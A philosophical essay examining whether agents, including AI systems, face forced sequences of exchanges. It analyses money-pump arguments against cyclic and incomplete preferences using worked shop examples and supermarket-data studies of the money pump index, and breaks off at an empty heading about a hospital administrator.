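# Whether real agents, including AI systems, ever face forced sequences of exchanges

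## Money pumps and the option to walk away

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent who makes it, that ends with the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue about which preferences are rational. The usual example is an agent with cyclic preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the agent starts with A, it will pay a small charge to trade A for C, another to trade C for B, and a third to trade B for A, so it ends up with A again and less money. Proponents of the argument conclude that preferences that allow this loss are irrational.

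Writers on artificial intelligence have also used the argument. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) reconstructs a version he traces to Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It holds that developers will work hard to make advanced systems competent, that a competent system will not be open to money pumps, and that an advanced system will therefore behave as if it maximised expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility scores every possible outcome, weights the scores by probability and picks the option with the highest total. Bales thinks the argument fails, partly because he doubts that money pumps are much of a danger in practice.

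A common reply to money pumps is that nobody has to trade, so an agent who sees the series coming can keep what it has. This assumes that the agent can do so without loss, which is often untrue. Milk goes off, contracts expire, and some programs must output a move on every turn. The reply would not apply to a forced sequence, in which the agent must give up what it holds at every choice. Whether anyone ever faces such a sequence is largely an empirical question about shops, exchanges and software. But we have to look at philosophers' money pumps first, because philosophers already use the word "forced" when discussing them, mostly to mean something else.

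### The dean's three contracts

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the earliest example of a money pump in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells it as a scene in a dean's office. The candidate already has contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers C to A because it pays a lot more, B to C because it brings more prestige for slightly less money, and A to B for the same reason. The dean knows her preferences. He charges her $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean is offering her contract C again.

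In the standard money pump, the agent pays only once. Let A− be contract A less a small payment, and let X ≻ Y mean that she prefers X to Y. Her preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and if the payment is small enough, she also prefers A− to B. (Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another does so by some margin, and so would pay at least a little for it. Otherwise she could escape by never being willing to pay.) The exploiter offers her C for A, then B for C, then A− for B. If she judges each offer as though it were the only one, she accepts all three and ends with A−.

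A candidate who knows the offers in advance does better, and a fair argument has to let her know them, since losing to someone better informed doesn't show that she is irrational. Frederic Schick made this reply in 1986. She can use backward induction, which means choosing now by first working out what she would choose at each later step. At the third offer she would be holding B and would swap it for A−. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to A−, while declining would leave her with C, which she prefers, so she would decline. That means accepting the first offer gets her C and declining it leaves her with A. She accepts, and leaves the office as an assistant professor on $6,000, having paid the exploiter nothing.

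She escapes the money pump because she has the right to stop once she holds C. People tend to describe this as refusing to trade, which is not quite right, because she does make the first trade.

### Paying up front

Dougherty points out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) that the foresight reply works only if declining the first trade secures the status quo. Wlodek Rabinowicz had already found a case in which it does not, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). His exploiter makes exactly three offers, and if the agent declines one, he repeats it in the next round. In the last round she accepts whatever he offers, because every offer is a swap for something she prefers. Reasoning back from that round, she sees that she will eventually end up with A− if she accepts the first offer and B if she declines it. She prefers A− to B, so she accepts the first offer and pays.

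This calculation has a soft spot. It includes a forecast of what she would do after declining the first offer, and by its own lights declining the first offer is irrational. Why should she trust herself to choose rationally after that? Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, get round the difficulty by reversing the order of the offers. In the dean's office their Upfront Money Pump would open with a bare demand: pay $20 and keep your professorship. If the candidate declines, the dean will offer B for A, and if she declines that as well he will offer C for A. Accepting any offer ends the business. She reasons from the bottom of the list upwards:

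| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: C for A | C | A | Accepts, since she prefers C to A |
| Second: B for A | B | C, by way of the third offer | Accepts, since she prefers B to C |
| First: A− for A | A− | B, by way of the second offer | Accepts, since she prefers A− to B |

So she pays $20 to keep a contract she already had. The argument no longer depends on how she would behave after acting irrationally. Suppose it were rational to decline the first offer. Then she would still trust her own judgement at the second offer, where she would take B because declining again would only get her C. Declining the first offer would therefore amount to choosing B over A−, against her preference, so it could not have been rational.

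If a one-cent difference never changes how an agent with cyclic preferences ranks neighbouring options in the cycle, she can be made to pay any amount. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz construct a long series of offers, each one cent cheaper than the last, in which she pays over a million dollars at the start to receive no further offers.

Yet she may decline every offer in the Upfront Money Pump, and if she refuses all three, she keeps contract A and all her money. But she can foresee that she would want C at the third offer, so she does not follow this plan. One might object that the plan is not really open to her at the start, since she cannot make her later self carry it out, and that paying is therefore sensible. Gustafsson accepts that paying is sensible *given her preferences*. He criticizes the preferences themselves, since their cyclic structure is the only thing that prevents her from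 keeping A without paying.

Dougherty's own pump has the same feature. His agent starts with a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream, and prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate. The seller proposes one swap along each step of the cycle and charges for one of them. Whatever she does about the other two swaps, each swap gives her a flavour she likes better than the one she gives up, so she makes all three. She finishes with one pint of each, as before, and less money. Refusing a single swap does not restore the original position, but refusing all three does. (The argument is narrower than the others. It needs preferences that stay the same however much ice cream she has, and choices that do not influence one another.)

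Anyone who says the agent should refuse every offer must therefore explain how she can do so. Edward McClennen's answer, now known as resolute choice, is that she adopts a plan at the start and sticks to it. Gustafsson considers six versions of this idea and rejects them all. In the simplest, the candidate at the third offer prefers C, all things considered, but keeps A because she once decided to. Gustafsson regards choosing against one's own present preference as irrational. In another version, adopting the plan removes her ability to deviate. Gustafsson replies that this adds an option missing from the original problem, and that an exploiter could charge her for it anyway. Not everyone will find these replies decisive, but it matters more here that even a resolute agent can refuse throughout only if declining every offer is one of the plans available to her.

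### Two senses of "forced"

Gustafsson classifies a money pump as *forcing* when rationality requires the agent to go along with the exploitation at each step. The Upfront pump is forcing in this sense, even though the candidate is free to leave and has three chances to decline.

The contrast is with pumps that merely permit a loss. Take someone with incomplete preferences, who for some pair of options has neither a preference nor indifference between them. She holds an apple. She can keep it, or go on to a second choice between an orange and the same apple slightly bruised. She would rather have the sound apple than the bruised one, but she has no preference between the bruised apple and the orange. If she goes on, it seems that she may take either, and she may therefore finish with a bruised apple when she could have kept a sound one. Nothing requires it of her. Gustafsson thinks little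 of this as a way of making money, because the exploiter may find that he has only swapped an orange for an apple, and he goes on to build a more elaborate pump against incomplete preferences that is forcing. (Elliott Thornley's proposed rule for such agents, never to choose anything one likes less than an option one has already turned down, would stop the loss at the second choice.)

In ordinary speech, by contrast, a trade is forced when the agent has no way to decline it. The agent then has no *null action*, meaning an option that leaves the agent's holdings and commitments as they are. A trade can be forced in either sense without being forced in the other. The candidate facing the Upfront pump has a null action at every step, but rationality requires her not to take it. A tenant whose lease has ended and cannot be renewed has no null action, but if two other flats suit her equally well,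 rationality does not require her to take either one in particular, and she has not been money-pumped.

Removing the null action does not by itself produce a loss, even for an agent with cyclic preferences. Gustafsson (2013) dropped the series of trades and had the professor choose once from all three posts. He stipulated that the agent "is forced to choose an alternative"; whichever post the professor picks, there is another he likes better. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replies that one can stipulate that a choice takes place but not what the chooser prefers when all three options are available. He borrows John Broome's character Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering and home to Rome, but prefers mountaineering to home because staying in would look cowardly. Maurice can still choose Rome from the full set and be content with it. Levy's point also applies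 to forced sequences. To show that an agent will lose, one has to know how it chooses from the options it actually has, and its preferences between pairs may not determine that.

### A principle that needs an exit

The main premise of Gustafsson's arguments is the Principle of Unexploitability. As *Money-Pump Arguments* states it, the principle forbids an agent to follow a plan that leads to X− when four conditions hold. First, X− is certainly worse than X in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. Second, the agent prefers X to X−. Third, the agent also has a plan available that leads to X, and this is the *only* available plan that amounts to walking away from all of the exploiter's offers. Fourth, the agent knows what decision problem it faces.

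The third condition requires that the agent have a walk-away plan available, which means it could decline every offer in the series. A forced sequence removes that option, so the principle no longer applies. An agent that loses money in a forced sequence has not violated the principle and, by Gustafsson's definition, has not been exploited. So a critic who hopes to rescue the money-pump argument by pointing to agents who cannot decline can no longer rely on the principle that supported the argument, and needs another one.

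A broader test would count it as a fault to end up with X− when one could have had X, whether or not one could have walked away. Gustafsson rejects this test for two reasons. The first comes from a pump due to John Cantwell. The agent picks one of three routes, and at the end of each she chooses a slightly worse version of one good over the next good in the cycle. Whichever route she picks, another would have given her the original version of the good she ends up with. But she may well finish with something she likes better than what she brought, and the "exploiter" may have to give up something valuable to collect a small sum. Gustafsson does not count that as exploitation. The second reason is that the test would count too much as faulty. Suppose there is an endless series of offers, each adding a little money, but anyone who accepts them all must return everything and pay a penalty. Ordinary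 preferences for more money can look faulty in that case.

Neither reason matters much in the cases relevant here. Real series of trades are finite, and Bales sets endless ones aside for that reason when he discusses AI. Money an agent wastes is still a loss to it, even if nobody else profits. Dougherty makes the ice-cream seller in his example a kindly old gentleman who charges a token fee, so that malice plays no part.

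For forced sequences, it therefore seems reasonable to measure the *loss due to preferences*, which is what an agent pays beyond the cheapest available way to reach the same final holding. This separates losses from inconsistent preferences from losses that occur because things run out. If an agent knows a finite series in advance, looks ahead and has consistent preferences over the final outcomes, it has no loss due to preferences. It picks the outcome it likes best among those it can reach, which is never a needlessly expensive version of another reachable outcome. An agent with cyclic preferences might have such a loss. This standard is not Gustafsson's, and his proofs do not show that falling short of it is irrational.

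### Whether it matters how often this happens

Gustafsson thinks it doesn't matter how often such situations arise. His Principle of Preferential Invulnerability holds that if a set of preferences would force its owner to violate a requirement of rationality in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. He reasons that there is "no rational luck", so whether a person is rational should not depend on whether she happens to run into a crooked dean. He adds that he is not trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful, or that cyclic ones are likely to do any harm. David Lewis made a similar point about betting arguments in a passage that Levy quotes. Lewis wrote that the victim's opinions are contradictory even though there are not many "sneaky Dutchmen" around and one can always refuse to do business with them.

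A philosopher who accepts all this has no need of forced sequences. One possible case is enough, and the Upfront pump supplies it.

Bales wants to predict how advanced AI systems will behave, so he gives little weight to merely possible cases. He sees "no benefits to being immune to purely hypothetical exploitation". For a money pump to do damage, other agents have to know about the system's preferences, and some of them must have both the desire and the means to exploit it. If the cycle involves a rare mineral, for example, the exploiter has to have some. Even then, an exploiter will usually find it more convenient to use fraud, threats or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of those. Making a system immune also takes effort that could have gone into improving it at something else, such as reasoning about finance, and choosing consistently across every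 conceivable situation takes a lot of computation. Bales gives the example of company boards, which survive in competitive markets although they decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Presumably either nobody exploits those cycles or the benefits of voting outweigh the losses.

But in a footnote he allows that an agent could suffer the same loss without an exploiter, if events happened to present it with the wrong choices in the wrong order. He thinks this justifies only a limited immunity, covering the sequences that are likely to come up naturally. That seems right, and how much immunity an agent needs is then an empirical question. If refrigerators, expiry dates and trading rules regularly forced agents through their own preference cycles, with no option to keep what they had, developers would have reason to remove the cycles whether or not anyone tried to exploit the agents.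 If this hardly ever happens, Bales's doubts stand. Any prediction about AI therefore depends mostly on how often such sequences occur, which is irrelevant to Gustafsson's argument.

### Can anybody abstain?

Some philosophers have held that we cannot really abstain. Pascal tells readers who would rather not bet on whether God exists that they must, because they are already embarked. William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), calls an option "forced" when there is no way to avoid choosing one of the alternatives, such as accepting a truth or going without it. Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (written in 1926), says that all our lives we are in a sense betting, and that whenever we go to the station, we bet that a train will run.

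This is partly right, since doing nothing has consequences and whoever does nothing has chosen them. But it falls well short of showing that anyone must *exchange* anything. In the same sentence, Ramsey goes on to say that if we lacked enough confidence in the train we would "decline the bet and stay at home". His traveller has a null action, which lets him keep his fare. James likewise gives the choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one as an example of an option that is not forced, because a person can avoid it by not going out.

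A traveller who stays at home may miss the appointment at the other end. The loss from doing nothing can range from zero to ruinous. In Pascal's wager, if his theology is right, it is as large as a loss can be, since a person who declines to bet gets the same result as one who bets against God. An agent can therefore have a null action available but lose too much by taking it. This is different from having no null action at all, and the distinction matters when the examples are groceries or futures contracts.

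For any real series of exchanges, then, there are four things to find out.

1. **Is there a null action at each step?** It is not enough that the agent chooses something. One of the options has to leave its holdings and commitments as they are.
2. **What does the null action cost?** A free one leaves the walk-away reply intact. A costly one weakens the reply by the amount that the agent loses through standing still.
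3. **Can the agent leave the whole series, and at what price?** A trader with no way to refuse the next deal may still be able to close the business, and an agent that foresees the series may be able to stay out of it.
4. **Would only an agent with inconsistent preferences lose?** Everyone who eats bread has to keep buying it. If a perfectly consistent agent would pay just as much, the loss comes from the circumstances, and it is no evidence against anybody's preferences.

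## A worked example with three goods that spoil

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would still choose the preferred good in each pair if it cost 2 coins more. The agent starts with A and faces three rounds. In each round its good spoils, and it must take a replacement from a shop or go without. It would rather have any of the three goods, at any price in the example, than go without. It cares only about which good it has at the end and how many coins it has spent. It knows all the offers in advance and uses backward induction.

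Whether a loss tells us anything about the agent's preferences depends on what the shop stocks.

### One item on the shelf

The simplest shop sells only C in the first round, only B in the second and only A in the third, at 1 coin each. The agent buys all three. It ends up with A again and 3 coins fewer, and its receipts look just like those of the professor in the dean's office.

But every agent would make the same purchases. An agent that ranks A over B over C buys C, B and A for 3 coins, and so does one that doesn't care which good it has, because the alternative is to have nothing. There was no cheaper way to finish with A. The loss of 3 coins is therefore due entirely to spoilage and not to the agent's preferences. A list of trades is not enough to identify a money pump, because it leaves out the agent's other options.

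### Renewal for one coin

Now suppose the shop will renew the agent's good for 1 coin or swap it for another at a price of 3 coins. The agent can swap A for C, C for B, or B for A, so each swap brings a good it prefers but costs 2 coins more than renewal. The table works backwards from the last round, counting coins from each round to the end.

| Round | Good held | If it renews | If it swaps | Choice |
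|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | A for 1 | C for 3 | Swap |
| 3 | B | B for 1 | A for 3 | Swap |
| 3 | C | C for 1 | B for 3 | Swap |
| 2 | A | C for 4 | B for 6 | Swap |
| 2 | C | B for 4 | A for 6 | Swap |
| 1 | A | B for 7 | A for 9 | Swap |

The agent swaps three times and ends with A, having paid 9 coins. Renewing A three times would have cost 3 coins, the least anyone can pay to keep A here, so spoilage accounts for 3 of the 9 coins and the cycle for the other 6. An agent that ranks A over B over C renews each time. An agent that wants C badly enough pays 5 coins, for one swap and two renewals. That is the least C can cost in this shop, so the agent loses nothing because of its preferences.

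Foresight allowed the candidate in the dean's office to stop once she held contract C, but it doesn't help here. The last round comes whatever the agent did earlier, and the agent always swaps then. An agent that judged each round on its own would make exactly the same trades as one that planned ahead.

However, the loss depends on the number of rounds, because the agent loses 6 coins for each complete lap of the cycle. An agent that deals with the shop only once or twice never completes a lap. After two rounds it has B for 6 coins, and there is no cheaper way to get B, so it loses nothing through its preferences. An agent that goes through three, four or five rounds loses 6 coins, and one that goes through six loses 12.

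Renewal works as a null action that costs money, and renewing every time is a walk-away plan that costs 3 coins. That cost gives the agent no reason to swap, because every other route costs more. If a grocer sells the renewals and an exploiter sells the swaps, the case meets the conditions of the Principle of Unexploitability, because the agent pays 9 coins for A when it could have refused all the exploiter's offers and had A for 3. So spoilage makes very little difference to the money-pump argument as long as renewal is available.

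### No renewal

In the third shop, the agent can never get a fresh unit of the good it has just lost. If it held A, it can have B for 1 coin or C for free. If it held B, it can have C for 1 coin or A for free, and if it held C, it can have A for 1 coin or B for free. In each case, it prefers the good that costs a coin. The eight routes through the three rounds lead to four results.

| Times it pays | Routes | Final good | Total cost |
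|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, C, B, A | A | 0 |
| 1 | Three routes | C | 1 |
| 2 | Three routes | B | 2 |
| 3 | A, B, C, A | A | 3 |

The cyclic agent pays in the last round, whatever it holds. It also pays in the second round. If it holds B at that point, paying for C leads to A for 2 coins over the two rounds, while taking A for free leads to B for 1, and it prefers A. If it holds C, paying for A leads to B for 2 coins, while taking B for free leads to C for 1, and it prefers B. In the first round, paying leads to A for 3 coins in total, and not paying leads to B for 2. It prefers A even at the higher price, so it pays here too and follows the route A, B, C, A.

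A far-sighted agent that ranks A over B over C takes the free route. It begins with C, which it likes least, because C leads to B and B leads back to A without charge. It does need the foresight. A short-sighted agent with the same ranking would pay for B, take A for nothing, then pay for B again and finish with B for 2 coins. (That isn't a loss due to preferences, since nobody can get B for less. The agent did badly because it didn't look ahead.)

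The shop hands over one unit of each good on both the free route and the route that costs 3 coins. The cyclic agent therefore pays 3 coins for the same goods that the consistent agent gets for free in a different order. This loss comes entirely from the cycle, not from spoilage. The shop could double its prices and take 6 coins, since each preference holds even when the preferred option costs 2 coins more.

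### Is the cyclic agent at fault?

Without renewal, the agent has no walk-away plan, so the Principle of Unexploitability does not apply. Paying 3 coins for A when A was available for nothing can therefore count against the agent only under the broader test.

Gustafsson's objection to that test, which he bases on Cantwell's pump, does not apply here, because the agent finishes with the good it started with and the shop gives up nothing extra to collect its 3 coins. Gustafsson also writes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that giving exploiters "a free lunch" is worrying in a way that merely choosing a worse sequence is not. The shop gets a free lunch even though the agent cannot leave. In his principle, the walk-away plan shows what the agent could have had without paying, and the free route does the same in this shop.

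In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz questioned whether exploitability necessarily proves irrationality, and suggested that rationality in action is a local matter. Judged locally, the cyclic agent does nothing wrong, because in each round it picks the option that leads to the result it prefers. Gustafsson can accept this and still hold that the agent's preferences are at fault.

Some evidence against the preferences does not depend on an exit. Suppose the shop let the agent choose directly from the four results in the table. For each result, the agent prefers one of the others, so it cannot simply pick the best. For such cases, *Money-Pump Arguments* uses the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which excludes a result if some other result beats it and also beats everything that it beats. A for nothing beats A for 3 coins, and it also beats B for 2 coins, the only result that A for 3 coins beats.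 The rule therefore excludes only A for 3 coins, which is the result the agent gets when it chooses round by round.

I think this is a fair reason to call the preferences defective for practical purposes, although it falls short of the proof Gustafsson wants.

### Trusting oneself after a mistake

The calculation has the same weakness as Rabinowicz's pump with repeated offers, since it assumes that the agent will choose rationally after an irrational choice. That pump also runs for three rounds whatever the agent does, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that a proof that works for the Upfront pump fails for it. The proof fails at the same point for the no-renewal shop.

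Suppose, for contradiction, that it is rational to take C for nothing in the first round. The agent then still trusts itself in the second round. Taking B would lead to C for 1 coin, while paying for A guarantees a result at least as good and might lead to B for 2 coins, which the agent prefers. So it pays for A and ends with B for 2 coins. To get a contradiction, we would have to show that paying in the first round leads to A for 3 coins, which the agent likes even more. But if paying in the first round was a mistake, the agent may not be able to rely on its later choices.

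Expecting a single slip is enough to change the result. Suppose the agent thinks that, if it paid for B in the first round and reached the last round holding A, it would take C for free instead of paying for B. Then in the second round, having paid for B, it would take A for free, because that leads to C for 1 coin, which it prefers to A for 3. Paying in the first round therefore leads to C for 1 coin, and not paying leads to B for 2. The agent prefers B for 2, so it does not pay in the first round. It ends with B at the lowest possible price, and its preferences have cost it nothing. The forecast is consistent because the slip would come only after the agent had paid in the first round, which has turned out to be irrational. Expecting a similar slip also helps the agent in the shop with renewals, where it ends with B for 7 coins, again the lowest price.

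This leaves a gap in a proof that cyclic preferences are irrational. It matters less for predicting the behavior of an agent that runs the same procedure in every round, because an odd move in the first round gives such an agent no particular reason to expect another in the third.

Another way to close the gap, which the Upfront pump uses, is to arrange the choices so that the agent has none left once it does what backward induction recommends. An agent whose goods keep spoiling must keep replacing them, but it can commit to the replacements in advance. Suppose that in the first round it can pay 1 coin to sign up for a fixed series of deliveries that ends with A, or take C for free. In the second round, if it hasn't signed up, it can sign up for free for a delivery that ends with B, or take B for the moment and stay uncommitted. In the last round, an uncommitted agent can have either C or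 A for free, and would choose C. In the second round it would therefore sign up for B, which it prefers to C, so in the first round it pays the coin for A, which it prefers to B. If it had stayed uncommitted until the last round, it could have had A for free. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's proof for the Upfront pump still applies, even though the agent can never keep what it holds.

One defence of cyclic preferences uses Arif Ahmed's rule of self-regulation, under which an agent should avoid, if it can, any choice that may lead to a result it would have rejected from the full list. In the no-renewal shop, a self-regulating agent takes C for nothing, ends with B for 2 coins and loses nothing. Gustafsson's main reply in *Money-Pump Arguments* is that the proof for the Upfront pump also works against self-regulating agents. That reply applies to the shop with fixed deliveries, but not to the plain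 no-renewal shop, where the proof fails.

### Refusing to trade

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the common reply in four words: "just refuse the trade".

The crudest version of this is a policy of never trading. In the shop with renewals, the agent can follow it by renewing three times, which gets it A for 3 coins. But the policy makes agents miss trades they want, including consistent ones. An agent that ranks A over B over C but starts with C would keep renewing C, although a single swap would get it B for 2 extra coins, which it would gladly pay. In the other two shops, an agent that refuses every trade ends up with nothing.

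The post also describes a more flexible policy, a form of resolute choice, in which the agent rules out the endings where it has been pumped and sticks to a plan that reaches one of the others. This requires memory but not an exit, so the agent can use it when there is no renewal. It could plan to take C, B and A for nothing, but in the last round it would have to take A when it would rather pay for C. A plan to end with B for 2 coins is easier to keep, because only the first choice goes against the agent's preferences. So a cyclic agent can avoid the loss in all of these shops if it is willing at some point to choose what it likes less.

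The post objects that money-pump arguments forbid this by assuming Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only the options an agent can still reach should bear on its choice. Gustafsson defends the principle by treating missed opportunities as sunk costs, and asks why an agent that can no longer get A for nothing should turn down something it now prefers. This is a strong point against an agent that has to override a preference, but it is weaker when the agent has no preference to override.

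### Goods that the agent cannot compare

Suppose an agent has incomplete preferences. It prefers A+ to A, since A+ is A with a little extra. It has no preference between B and either of them, but it isn't indifferent either. A simple rule for such an agent is to keep what it holds unless it is offered something it prefers. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a version of this rule from economics, in which Bewley (2002) assumes that there is a default option and that the agent leaves it only for something it prefers. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) cites Mandler (2004), who used incomplete preferences to explain why people stay with the status quo.

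The rule protects the agent because every trade it makes is an improvement. If its strict preferences are transitive (so that anything better than A+ is also better than A), it can never trade its way down from A+ to A. But it may miss gains, because an agent holding A will refuse to swap it for B even if it could then swap B for A+. The rule also needs a default, which renewal can supply when goods spoil. If renewal is impossible, the agent can't keep what it holds, and the rule gives no guidance unless something better is available.

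Thornley's rule is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down, so it depends on the agent's past refusals and not on what it holds. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that Thornley used the rule in 2023 against Gustafsson's argument that rational preferences must be complete. It also reports that Petersen (2023) developed Thornley's reply into a formal rule that makes agents with incomplete preferences invulnerable to money pumps.

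Gustafsson's forcing pump against incomplete preferences shows how Thornley's rule works. The agent holds A and is offered, in order, A less a small payment, A less a larger payment, B, and a slightly worse B. The offers stop once it accepts one. Gustafsson argues that the agent should take precautions against its own later choices. It might accept the worse B at the end, so it would do better to take B at the third offer. It might accept the larger payment at the second offer, so it should make the smaller one at the first. An agent that follows Thornley's rule does not need these precautions. After turning down the small payment it will not make the larger one, and after turning down B it will not take the worse B. It ends with either A or B and pays nothing.

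In that pump the agent could have kept A throughout. To test the rule without such a default, suppose the agent's old stock has spoiled and the shop has only A+ and B, at the same price. One more round follows, and the table gives four versions of it. The agent cannot compare D, a fourth good, with any of the others.

| On offer after A+ | On offer after B | Keep what you hold | Thornley's rule |
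|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | B or A | Renews B | Takes B |
| A+ | D or A | No guidance, so it may take A | Takes D |
| A+ | Only A | No guidance, so it may take B first and end with A | Forbids A, so the agent must not take B first |
| Only A | Only A | Ends with A | Forbids A, although every route ends there |

If an agent takes B first and is then offered D and A, it can end with A under the keep-what-you-hold rule, although it could have had A+ by taking it at the start and renewing it. Thornley's rule prevents this. If only A is left after B, his rule can't help because the agent has nothing else to take, so the agent has to look ahead before its first choice. It can see that choosing B means ending with A, and it prefers A+ to A, so it takes A+.

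If every route leaves the agent with only A, the rule read literally forbids the only possible outcome. The mistake is to count the first A+ as something the agent turned down, since that A+ would have spoiled before the end anyway. The agent cares only about its final good, so the rule should apply to the goods it could end up with, and A+ was never one of them.

Read this way, the rule protects the agent in any finite series without chance events, including forced sequences. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it can reach at least one final result that is no worse than any other it can reach. It can choose that result at the start and stick to it. It will then never finish with something worse than it could have had, and it never has to act against a preference, because no result it prefers can become available along the way. This argument does not assume that the agent can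 keep a good, renew it or walk away. The cyclic agent cannot make such a choice in the no-renewal shop, because each of the four results there is worse than another.

Gustafsson considers a similar policy, under which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He accepts that this policy would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he doubts that it does, because it is hard to see what would be irrational about departing from the plan. He may be right, but whether the agent loses anything depends on whether it follows the policy, which it can do even if rationality only permits it.

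The agent has to know what the shop will stock. If it takes B in the first round because it expects to find D in the second, and the shop has only A, it ends with A when it could have had A+. A bad forecast causes that loss, and a consistent agent with complete preferences could suffer it just as easily.

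## Food shopping and hospital budgets

Households face a version of the spoiling-goods problem every week, because they eat their food or it goes off, and they have to buy more at prices that change between trips. Economists can check whether a household's purchases over time fit any stable set of preferences, and can express any inconsistency in dollars.

### Bread and milk

If a household buys one basket of food when it could have had another for less, economists infer that it prefers the first. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives a small example with two goods, which we can take to be bread and milk.

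| | Price of a loaf | Price of a pint | The household buys | It pays | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 loaf, 2 pints | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 loaves, 1 pint | $5 | $4 |

The household's choice in week 1 suggests that it prefers the basket with more milk, and its choice in week 2 suggests the opposite. No stable ranking of the two baskets fits both purchases.

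Suppose a trader knows all this and has a loaf and two pints in stock. In week 1 he sells them to the household at shop prices for $5, and buys two loaves and a pint from the shop for $4. In week 2 he sells those for $5 and buys a loaf and two pints for $4. He now has the stock he started with and $2 more.

The household, however, has paid $10, the same as it would have paid the shop, so the trader hasn't made it any poorer. He has collected money the household was going to waste anyway, since the same two baskets would have cost only $8 in the opposite order. If the household doesn't mind which basket it eats in which week, its preferences cost it $2 whether or not a trader turns up. The trader also has to keep milk for a week, so the spoilage that forces the household to go on buying also makes it harder to exploit.

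The household has no null action, because its cupboard empties even if it buys nothing. But it does have renewal, because in week 2 it could have bought a loaf and two pints again for $4. A household with consistent preferences has to shop just as often but would not have made both purchases, so the need to buy food doesn't explain the loss.

### Two years of supermarket receipts

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, looked for such inconsistencies in checkout records from four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city. The records cover the food purchases of 494 households over 104 weeks, from June 1991 to June 1993. The researchers grouped the weeks into 26 four-week periods to reduce the effect of households stocking up in one week for the next.

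They then looked for cycles, in which a household's purchases imply that it prefers one basket to a second, perhaps the second to a third, and so on back to the first. Their *money pump index* gives the size of each one. For a cycle of two periods, with baskets x and x′ bought at prices p and p′, it is

[p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x)] / (p·x + p′·x′).

The index is the trader's profit divided by what the household spent in the two periods. In the bread and milk example, that is $2 out of $10, or 20%.

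Of the 494 households, 396 had at least one cycle. The average index for those households was about 6%, or $12.80 on the average monthly food bill of $213. That percentage applies only to spending in the periods that make up a cycle, not to everything they spent on food. These households had on average about three inconsistent pairs of periods out of a possible 325. If the three pairs don't overlap, they cover six of the 26 periods, and the loss is roughly $77 out of $5,500 over two years, or 1.4%.

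Even that may be too high. The records give shelf prices, but households sometimes paid less by using coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether pricing errors about as large as the coupon discounts could explain the cycles, and could not reject the hypothesis that the households were consistent. The test is biased towards that result, but they had to cut the assumed error to a fifth of its size before about 5% of the cycles became too large to explain. Changing tastes could also cause cycles, but for ice cream the inconsistencies were no larger between summer and winter than between winter and spring.

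However, finding no cycles in a household's purchases does little to rule out random choice. When the researchers simulated households that divided the same budgets at random, only three or four out of 494 violated the consistency condition.

Nobody extracted the $12.80. Echenique and colleagues call their arbitrager "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real ones would drive inconsistent consumers out of the market. The index measures the profit available to someone who knew a household's purchases in advance, could hold stock between periods and had no costs of his own. It is not evidence that anyone was in that position. The households also didn't have to buy everything in the records. They had to eat, but they could have gone without ice cream, nuts or coffee for a month.

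### Disputes over the index

With 26 periods there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so the original study examined only those of up to four periods. In a comment on the paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that the exact mean and median are too hard to compute for large datasets. Kader's *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) avoids this problem by sampling cycles of every length at random. On the same supermarket data, this gives an average of 6.07%, compared with 6.10% for the short cycles, so leaving out longer cycles made almost no difference. The choice of cycle for each household matters more. The average is 3.4% using each household's lowest-scoring cycle and 9.4% using its highest-scoring one.

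Lanier and colleagues object to taking an average at all, because a household's average can rise when its choices become more consistent. In their example, a household has four cycles worth $2, $1, $2 and $1, for an average of $1.50. A slight change to one purchase removes both $1 cycles, and the average rises to $2. They prefer to measure the most a trader could collect in total, which is $2 both before and after the change. They prove that this total equals the least the household can have wasted, provided that its tastes are stable and its satisfaction adds up across periods.

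Suppose a family buys one unit each of two goods at $1 apiece one week, then two units of each at $2 apiece in a holiday week. A trader who accepts a loss in the first week can make $2 overall, but the family may just want more food for the holiday. Lanier and colleagues therefore also define a stricter total, under which the trader may not lose money in any period. By that measure, the family's purchases are consistent, as they are under the original index.

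*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (2025) compared people's consistency in experiments with their consistency at the supermarket and found no correlation on the money pump index or on several alternative measures. Inconsistent grocery purchases are therefore weak evidence about how the same person would choose elsewhere.

### The hospital administrator

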